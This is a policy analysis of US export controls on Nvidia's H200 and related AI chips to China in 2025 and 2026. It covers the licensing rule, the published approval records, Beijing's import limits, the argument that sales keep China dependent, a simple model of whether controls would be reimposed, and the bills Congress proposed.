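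A government stake in Nvidia would be a much stronger incentive not to reimpose controls. Trump told the *New York Post* in early December 2026 that he had thought about one and that "maybe I should do it," as Cameron reported. The government took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025. The same share of Nvidia would be worth roughly $400 billion, judging by the rise in its market value when Huang returned. If a snapback lowered the share price by 3 percent, the government would see a paper loss of $12 billion within minutes of the announcement, about as much as a year of tariffs on $50 billion of chip sales.

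### A security control with a price

The shares matter more for what China can infer from them. A 25 percent tariff does not make an H200 any less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip is safe to sell, there is no security reason to restrict it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said in August 2025 that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. Bessent presented the 15 percent deal as a model for other companies that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

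One could defend the charge as a kind of pollution tax, which makes a company pay for the risk it imposes on others and discourages some sales, but only if the rate rose with the danger each chip posed. The government did ask for more on the H200 than on the H20, but the negotiations Huang described were about what Nvidia would pay, with offers from 15 to 50 percent for the same chip. He also said Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same 25 percent on Blackwell chips, which are far more powerful.

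If a company can pay to have a control lifted, China may expect that it can get one lifted by offering concessions. After breaking a deal, it could offer to buy more American goods or allow more magnet exports, and hope that Washington would accept. This expectation would lower its estimate of *q*, the chance of a snapback. But China had already seen the administration treat the H20 as part of a trade bargain in July 2025, before anyone announced a revenue share, so the payments may have mostly confirmed what it already believed.

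The government's share also gives a president a tempting alternative to reimposing export controls. If China broke a deal, he could raise the tariff to 50 percent, say he had punished the breach and collect more money. But most of the cost might fall on Nvidia, which says it has been unable to pass any of the current tariff on to its Chinese customers. If its China sales earned the company's overall gross margin of about 75 percent, Nvidia could keep selling there without losing money on each chip until the tariff reached about three quarters of the price.

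## The H200 approvals of 2025 and 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Eight months earlier his administration had stopped sales of the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing performance.

Officials had considered everything from sending China no AI chips to sending enough of every kind to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). *US prepared to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Nellis, Freifeld and Martina, 2025) reports that they saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips, which Trump would not allow, and selling no American chips, which they believed would help Huawei win customers.

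As with the H20, several things could have influenced Trump's decision. He and Xi had agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. Huang had lobbied for months and met Trump five days before the announcement. A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump thought the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

The argument about Huawei is weaker than it sounds. A Huawei system can match an Nvidia one by using more electricity and linking many more chips, but this quickly uses up Huawei's small supply of chips. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nearly a year after Trump's decision, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that the H200 had capabilities that Chinese alternatives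 had yet to match.

### Between the H20 and Blackwell

The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. Washington has kept the H100 from China since 2022. The table compares the H200 with the H20 and with the B200, a leading Blackwell chip, using Nvidia's specifications.

| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance (BIS formula) | 2,368 | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
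| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Status after December 8, 2025 | Allowed with a license | Allowed with a license | Barred |

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20, while the B200 has only 2.3 times that of the H200. The extra processing matters most for training. The H200's memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, is only 20 percent higher than the H20's.

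Officials had justified the H20 ban by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. About 400 H200s in one place would meet the legal definition of a supercomputer by the Institute for Progress's method, or about 3,000 by the House Select Committee's. By either method, it would take fewer H200s than H20s to meet the definition.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put Trump's decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It had until then reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. The new rule kept the license requirement but promised to judge each application on its merits, provided the chip and the sale met these conditions:

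- **Performance.** The chip must score below 21,000 on the BIS formula and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the ceiling just high enough to include it.
- **American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
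- **Volume.** China and Macau may receive at most half as much of a given chip as American customers have received since it went on sale.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's specifications.
- **Users.** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer must keep such users from renting them remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and list any intended remote customers from China and several other countries.

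If a model is trained on chips rented from a cloud company, the company also needs permission from BIS to give the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) to undisclosed users.

Many of these conditions depend on certifications by the exporter, which profits from the sale. The exporter gets much of its information about security and remote customers from the Chinese buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check the certifications, but checking who is using a data center in China is much harder than testing a chip in an American laboratory.

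The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips would go to China from another country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data center elsewhere. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States first, where they incur the 25 percent tariff.

BIS can now also interrupt sales by disqualifying a testing laboratory, which it may do at any time and for any reason, even by a letter to one exporter. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another qualified one. But the rule sets no conditions on the Chinese government's behavior, so it does not define a breach that would lead BIS to cut off sales.

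### Who received approvals

Export licenses are confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the leaders of the responsible congressional committees demand the records, as the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks explained when it announced one such demand. A committee can also publish the records if it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published them on November 19, 2026, six months after the last approvals they show.

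The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total from the records, 879,868, which covers December 2025 through May 2026 and includes H200s and MI325Xs.

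| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | About 608,000 |

The others probably include ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com, and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* named all four among the companies Washington had cleared for up to 75,000 H200s each.

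All four buyers named in the table are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together they received 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. But the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after they had received their licenses. The list mainly restricts Pentagon purchasing, and BIS uses a separate definition of the military users who may not receive chips.

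Committee chairman Brian Mast said that Nvidia's applications mentioned two smaller companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts." The *New York Times* had found that both had empty offices and ties to companies under sanctions. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. But every application in the records carried a low rating for diversion risk, so the rating evidently did little to separate safe buyers from doubtful ones.

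Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw the totals more favorably. He told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four, so it did not seem to be approving everything. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because the volume cap would have forced BIS to turn down many of the chips anyway. In October 2025 Huang put lifetime sales outside China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, at about 4 million. Even if all of those had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have let Nvidia send China only 2 million.

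The approved H200s and MI325Xs would also provide more than four times as much processing performance as the H20s Chinese companies had ordered before the April 2025 ban. Those orders totaled about 1.3 million chips.

### China limits its own imports

Nvidia shipped none of the chips for months. In February a Commerce official told Congress that the company had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On May 11 the committee's records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". The Chinese government had told the country's technology companies to wait, and Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month to try to break the deadlock.

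In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to The Information, a technology publication. The total might be below 200,000. Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese chips for inference, where American chips were easier to replace than in training.

When Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, he called the shipments so far "trivial," according to Quaggin.

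ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August under import licenses that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

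By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Demand was strong. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or over $100,000 a chip, about three times the price a year earlier.

The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, those sales come to about 130,000 chips at most. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had delivered but not yet counted as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

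On November 17 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits are the most likely reason, though the company also faced growing scrutiny in Washington.

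Customers in China and Hong Kong still provided about $11 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, or about 9.5 percent. The licensed chips made up less than 25 percent of that $11 billion. The total would include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centers abroad if Nvidia counted customers by headquarters. If it counted them by billing address, its unlicensed sales in China must have grown a great deal.

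Some of Nvidia's future sales in China may not need an H200 license. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia could therefore lose the H200 licenses and still have a lot of Chinese revenue to protect.

### Pressure inside the Commerce Department

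Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

It is unclear whether any of those departments appealed. Trump had already publicly promised the sales, so officials at the Defense or State Department may have seen little point in an appeal that he would ultimately decide.

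The House committee released its records on November 19, as The Information's report was drawing attention. In response to the records, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies." That could be true even if Kessler overrode some of those agencies. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes.

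BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. The process could therefore be both slow and rushed, with applications waiting for months and then receiving little scrutiny once he wanted them approved. The same arrangement would let one official stop the sales quickly if he chose to.

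Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have been slower to restrict Nvidia's sales. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on November 11 that he had stalled new curbs on its sales to China, although Trump had approved action three times. Five days later, BIS published the rule against renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in other countries. Unusually, BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule, according to Inquisitr.

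A president can legally restore controls in a day, but if the report is right, doing so could take longer in practice. A commerce secretary who talks to Nvidia's general counsel several times a day can delay an order without openly refusing it. But the November rule suggests a determined White House can bypass him by having someone else write the restrictions.

### From a banned H20 to a licensed H200

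In April 2025 the Commerce Department said it was restricting the H20 to "safeguard our national and economic security," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The administration promised licenses for the chip in July, and in December it allowed sales to China of the H200, which has several times the H20's processing performance.

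Allowing sales of the H20 made it easier to approve the H200. Officials now had to decide only which restricted AI chips China could have, rather than whether it should have any. They could also reuse their arguments about Huawei and about China getting less than Nvidia's best chips. The former officials who protested in July 2025 had warned that China would ask for more after getting the H20.

It is less clear that China asked for these chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then restricted imports of the H200 too, which would be odd if it had bargained for either. But by refusing the H20, it ended up with an offer of the more powerful H200. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that holding out gets them better chips, whether or not they had planned it.

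Nvidia's China revenue at the time cannot explain the H200 decision, because the company had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s in the preceding quarter. If lobbying was decisive, it relied on the promise of future sales. The truce with Xi would explain the decision equally well.

The sequence also makes it less clear what snapback would mean. If China broke its side of the truce, Washington could return to its position of November 2025, when it licensed the H20 but not the H200, or to that of May 2025, when it allowed neither chip. Officials could call either one a restoration of the controls, and industry would push for the milder one. Unless an agreement specifies which controls would return, each concession may become the new starting point.

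### Approved chips as an expected sale

A company with a license can order parts, reserve factory capacity and promise delivery dates, and its customers can design data centers around the chips. If BIS then revokes the license, the company can point to canceled orders and unsold stock, whereas before the approval it could complain only about a market it had never been allowed to enter.

If the estimate of 130,000 sales is roughly right, about 750,000 of the approved chips remain unsold. At $25,000 each, they would bring in about $19 billion. The chipmakers would keep a little over $9 billion of that after the 25 percent tariff and production costs of another 25 percent. They could say a cutoff had taken that $9 billion from them, although they have not yet earned any of it.

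The political weight of this revenue depends on whether anyone is counting on it, and Nvidia's forecasts currently leave it out. Spread over the usual four-year life of a license, $19 billion would be about 1 percent of the company's revenue at its current rate. Nvidia could also sell H200s to other customers, which it could not easily do with the H20s it wrote off in 2025. P is therefore low for now, largely because of Beijing.

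That could change without any new decision in Washington. If Beijing approved large imports, Nvidia could resume shipments under any licenses still in force and put the sales back into its forecasts. The profits at risk from a snapback would then rise within a quarter or two. China could therefore make a cutoff more costly for American companies shortly before breaking a deal.

Washington can still withhold chips that have not shipped. But chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the stockpile there is anywhere near 600,000, a US cutoff would come too late for most of the approved chips. Beijing could respond to a cutoff by letting the stockpiled chips into the mainland.

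## The argument that selling chips keeps China dependent

Officials defended the H20 and H200 approvals partly by arguing that chip sales give the United States power over China, because a country that builds its AI on American chips will keep needing them. This argument gives people with no stake in Nvidia's profits a reason not to reimpose controls.

Howard Lutnick said on CNBC on July 15, 2025, that the United States should sell enough chips to China that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack," meaning American chips and the software that runs on them (Quartz). He thought China was quite capable of building its own chips, so the US should stay one step ahead to keep the Chinese buying. David Sacks said the same day that the US should hold back its best chips but take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks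 Says*).

Chipmakers add that revenue from China funds American research, and that a ban would give Huawei a protected market in which to grow. On this view, the US can have these benefits at little risk by selling China older chips and keeping the newest for itself.

### Who pays for the research

Designing a leading chip costs billions of dollars before the first sale, so a company with more customers can afford to spend more on the next design. The Semiconductor Industry Association has long made this argument, and relied on it in 2023 when it warned that unilateral controls could weaken American chipmakers. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American companies 37 percent of their revenue and force deep cuts in research.

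Nvidia's accounts do not fit that prediction. It spent $4.7 billion on research and development in the quarter that ended in October 2025, nearly 40 percent more than a year earlier, even though it was selling hardly any AI chips in China. Its revenue has since doubled. The prediction concerned a ban on every kind of chip, and it may still hold for companies that get a third or more of their revenue from China. But those are mainly toolmakers and Qualcomm, whose products the AI chip controls do not cover. The argument would become stronger again for Nvidia in a slump.

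### How firmly Nvidia's software holds developers

Jensen Huang made the dependence argument most fully in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that about half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that developers make Nvidia hard to displace. AI programs use routines that Nvidia has tuned to its own chips. A developer who switches to another chip must rewrite some of the code and then work out why the program runs slowly or gives different results. Huang compared this to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

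He was also thinking of customers outside China. Chinese labs release many of their models for anyone to download, and a model optimized for Nvidia's chips will also run best on those chips in the Middle East or Africa. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

Patel doubted that customers were so firmly tied to Nvidia's chips. He noted that Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, and that Tesla and Apple sold good cars and phones in China for years without locking in customers. Huang replied that people can easily change cars, but moving AI models to other chips takes a lot of work.

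Evidence from China partly supports each of them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) explains that DeepSeek has also released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, which reduces the rewriting that Huang described.

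Chinese labs have kept training on Nvidia chips even though Nvidia legally sold few AI chips to China between April 2025 and August 2026. They still had chips they had bought earlier, and they could rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Reliance on Nvidia's software can therefore continue for some time under a ban, at least one that labs can get around.

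### Huawei's protected market

In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea, according to Fortune (2025). In prepared remarks for House committees on December 1, 2026, he argued that without American competition, Huawei could use its home market to expand and to spread its technical standards. He compared this danger to 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became the world leader, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

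Huawei has gained customers. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in autumn 2026 that by Huawei's own count its Ascend chips had probably passed Nvidia's in China, though he gave no figures. Nvidia warned investors in August that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers.

But Huawei already has more demand than it can supply. Xu also said that it was far from meeting domestic demand, and he urged suppliers to work faster. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by late August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Huxiu reports that the price of another Huawei chip, the 950PR, rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during the year, mainly because memory became more expensive. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said that Chinese factories could not make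 enough advanced chips for both phones and AI.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because some people count chips while others measure computing power. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports stricter controls, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Feith also said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, Huawei would be making roughly 310,000 to 1.3 million chips. Huang's number is still higher, but even if it was correct, it would overstate how much computing power Huawei could supply.

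While factory capacity and memory supply limit Huawei's output, a customer that cannot buy from Nvidia mostly joins Huawei's waiting list. The ban may help Huawei more in the long run. Eager customers let it charge more and have reason to fix problems in its software. Huawei plans a new generation of chips in 2027 and another in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. If its suppliers can make them in large numbers, the customers it gained during the shortage may stay.

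Reopening sales does not necessarily end this protection, because Beijing provides much of it. Its import limits kept out most of the chips BIS had approved, and Nvidia took a $400 million charge related to the H200 in the first half of its fiscal year. Feith pointed out that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, none of which faced comparable US export controls.

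The 5G comparison also counts against Huang's argument. Huawei came to lead the 5G market while American companies were free to sell it chips. Those sales did not stop it from becoming a rival and probably helped it become one.

### Whether older chips are safe

Huang's argument that the sales carry little risk depends on China already having enough computing power. He told Patel that China has abundant energy, so it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel had asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company at first withheld it from the public. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, abundantly available in China.

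He also said that today's models were largely trained on Hopper chips such as the H200. If so, an H200 can still train a powerful model. Even if it takes four H200s to match one B300, the roughly 880,000 chips BIS approved would equal about 220,000 B300s, more than the highest of the estimates for Huawei's entire output in 2026.

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions, according to Feith. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek acknowledged in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Companies that want import permits have a reason to complain of shortages, but these admissions are also inconvenient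 for Beijing, which wants to show that China can manage without American chips.

Huang's claims are hard to reconcile. If China has all the computing power it needs, it does not depend on Nvidia for hardware, and a cutoff would do it little harm. If it does not, American chips would ease the shortage, which is the security risk the controls are meant to prevent.

### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that spreading American chips makes America safer. At Davos in January 2026 he called the H200 sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026) reports that he accepted that spreading American technology may have made sense for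 products such as telecommunications equipment, but argued that AI had far greater strategic consequences.

His reasoning relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train them. More chips then mean more capable models, whoever made the chips. Patel pressed Huang on this point, asking how it would help that a model like Mythos ran on Nvidia hardware if a Chinese lab built it first and used it to attack American software. Huang agreed that this would not be good, and said the answer was for the US to stay ahead and to talk with China about what not to use AI for.

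Patel argued that limiting China's chip supply would help even if China still had some chips. American labs could reach a dangerous capability first and give companies time to repair their software. China could also run fewer copies of a model, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang considered this argument extreme and said the same logic could justify banning sales of memory chips or electricity.

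Representative Brian Mast objects even to sales to civilian companies. He assumes that computing power in China will also serve the military, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

Amodei's company competes with Chinese labs, and he acknowledged in July 2026 that banning American businesses from using those labs' open-weight models, which anyone can download, would shield US AI companies from competition. He opposed such a ban and said this protection had never been his goal (news.baeke.info, 2026). Huang has complained that the controls make chip companies lose an entire market for the benefit of companies that build models. Huang's own commercial interest is at least as large as Amodei's. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony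 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The same advice at every date

If the industry is right that sales create dependence, a snapback would hurt China badly, which should make it reluctant to break a deal. But the reasons for selling would be just as good after a breach, because reimposing controls would still send customers to Huawei and push developers onto other software. Anyone who opposes controls for these reasons today should therefore also oppose restoring them in 2028 or 2030.

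In the snapback inequality, this adds a cost. Let L be the American influence that a cutoff would destroy. The government now reimposes controls only if:

S > wP + D + L

In the earlier example, S was 10, P was 4, D was 3 and w was 1. Without L, the right-hand side is 7 and the government acts. If L is 2 in the first year of a deal, the total is 9 and it still acts. If L has grown to 5 after several years, the total is 12 and it does not. By then the president has come to believe that the American position in China is too valuable to give up, though profits are the same and lobbyists have no more weight than before.

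Dependence also changes China's calculation. In the earlier example, China got 4 from keeping the deal, 6 from breaking it without a snapback, and 0 from breaking it with one. Suppose that dependence lowers China's payoff under a snapback from 0 to −3. If *q* is the chance of a snapback, breaking the deal is now worth 6 − 9*q* on average, so China cooperates when *q* is above about 22 percent, rather than 33 percent as before. A less likely snapback can therefore deter a dependent buyer. But if growing dependence also makes Washington more reluctant to reimpose controls, and *q* falls from 40 percent to 15 percent, China would gain more by breaking a deal that it would have kept at the start.

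The argument can even support loosening controls further. Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build. On that approach, the US would have to offer a better chip each time Huawei improved in order to keep its Chinese customers, regardless of what China had done in the meantime.

### Can a supporter escape the problem?

A supporter of sales could answer that if China fears losing American chips enough to keep its promises, the US never has to cut off sales and give up the influence it has built. But this deterrence works only if China believes the US would act after a breach. China has reason to doubt that when US officials say publicly that a cutoff would only help Huawei.

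China need not completely doubt a US threat to cut off chip sales. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 despite the same warnings about Huawei, so China cannot assume that people who accept the argument will always be in charge. But this defense works only because people who reject the argument might make the decision. Supporters who wanted the threat to be credible under a government that shared their view would have to favor binding that government in advance to carry it out.

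Supporters could also say that a breach changes the balance. Someone might accept the risk of selling H200s while China lets inspectors into its data centers, and reject it once China expels them. The expulsion would raise S, perhaps by enough to outweigh L. This position is consistent, and probably the best available to supporters. It works less well for a breach that reveals little about how China uses the chips, such as a failure to pay its share of a joint project. The US would then be enforcing the deal mainly to protect its reputation, and supporters would have to value that reputation more than the Chinese market.

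The US could also stop sales briefly, until China complied. If developers are as attached to Nvidia's software as Huang says, they will not abandon it in six months, and the stronger their attachment, the less a brief cutoff would damage American influence. The brief H20 ban is a discouraging precedent, though. Large Chinese orders did not return after it ended, partly because Beijing opposed them.

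China can choose how dependent to become, which is a problem for the whole strategy. Lutnick's word "addicted" was especially offensive in a country that remembers the opium trade, and China's effort to move away from foreign chips intensified after he used it, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by OODA Loop. A buyer that takes the threat of a cutoff seriously will hold spare stock and support a second supplier, while one that doesn't may become dependent but won't be deterred by the threat. The US would have to persuade China that supplies were safe as long as it kept the deal, which is difficult when US policy has changed so often for other reasons.

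John Moolenaar's proposal to sell China only chips slightly better than its own would keep China somewhat dependent while limiting the risk. In a letter to Lutnick in August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) paired it with a cap holding China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. Because Huawei makes so few chips, losing access to even slightly better ones would hurt China. The cap would also limit how much computing power China already had if it broke a deal. But to enforce the cap, officials would need to know how many chips China had, and estimates of the number smuggled in through 2025 vary more than fivefold.

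## Two fights over the defense bill, 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have tried twice to write limits on AI chip sales to China into law, so that the administration could not loosen them on its own. Both times, they tried to attach the limits to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure in the NDAA doesn't need its own floor vote, and a president who dislikes it has to veto the whole bill to stop it. Nvidia fought both attempts. It won in 2025 but seemed to be losing by early December 2026.

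### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern." The sponsors presented it as putting Americans first. According to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, they said it would block exports to China if "there is a backlog or demand for those chips in the United States."

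The act's effect would have depended on how officials read the word "demand." Nvidia could sell nearly every advanced chip it made in 2025, so some American company would almost always have wanted more. If officials read the word broadly, the act would have worked as a ban while chips were scarce and had little effect in a slump. It would have been strictest when Nvidia had plenty of other buyers and lost the least by giving up sales to China.

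In October 2025, the Senate passed its defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). As in the ZTE case, senators were voting on the whole bill, so the count is a poor measure of support for the chip controls. The House bill had no such provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

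Microsoft and Amazon supported the act because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. If that was true, a narrow version of the act would have cost the company little, but the broad version could have closed the Chinese market to it for years.

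The White House took Nvidia's side. Jensen Huang visited Trump and Republican senators on December 3 and told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would harm the United States even more than the Biden administration's abandoned limits on chip exports to most of the world. Negotiators published the final defense bill on December 7 without the act. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

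The administration may have opposed the act partly to stay free to make that announcement. It accepted the principle of serving Americans first, since the BIS rule of January 2026 requires exporters to certify that a sale to China will not delay any American order. But BIS can rewrite that rule whenever it likes, which it could not have done with the act. The White House therefore seems to have objected more to losing its discretion than to the restriction itself, and a president could object to that without prompting from Nvidia.

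### What the three bills of 2026 would do

Representative Brian Mast responded to the H200 decision within two weeks by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025. The bill would give Congress the kind of oversight over chip exports that it has over arms sales. His draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

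Under the bill, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*), though the president could veto the resolution. Even without a vote, lawmakers would learn of licenses before the chips shipped rather than months after approval.

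Besides adding oversight, Mast's version would have ended existing licenses and denied all new ones until the administration submitted a new national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Congress would in effect have reimposed controls itself, though not in response to any Chinese breach.

Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with two more senators from each party. The text of U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would add a license requirement for certain chips to the Export Control Reform Act. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists the main provisions:

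- A ban on exports of the most capable chips to foreign adversaries.
- A requirement that the Commerce Department certify, before it licenses other advanced chips, that the buyer will not support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work and that the sale will not harm America's technological lead.
- Faster exports to allies for trusted American companies.

The Commerce Department would also have to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The bill therefore keeps the main idea of the GAIN AI Act as one of several conditions. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites an estimate by Chris McGuire that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Companies asked BIS for permission to sell China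 more chips than that.

The bill's license exemption for trusted companies broadened its appeal. Mast's version would let them run restricted chips in their own data centers abroad without certain licenses. That would benefit large American cloud companies and Nvidia, which sells them the chips.

Lawmakers combined the AI OVERWATCH Act with two other bills. The table gives their main terms as of early December, based on *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

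| Bill | Main terms | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Nvidia, AMD and foreign cloud companies |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and their foreign customers |
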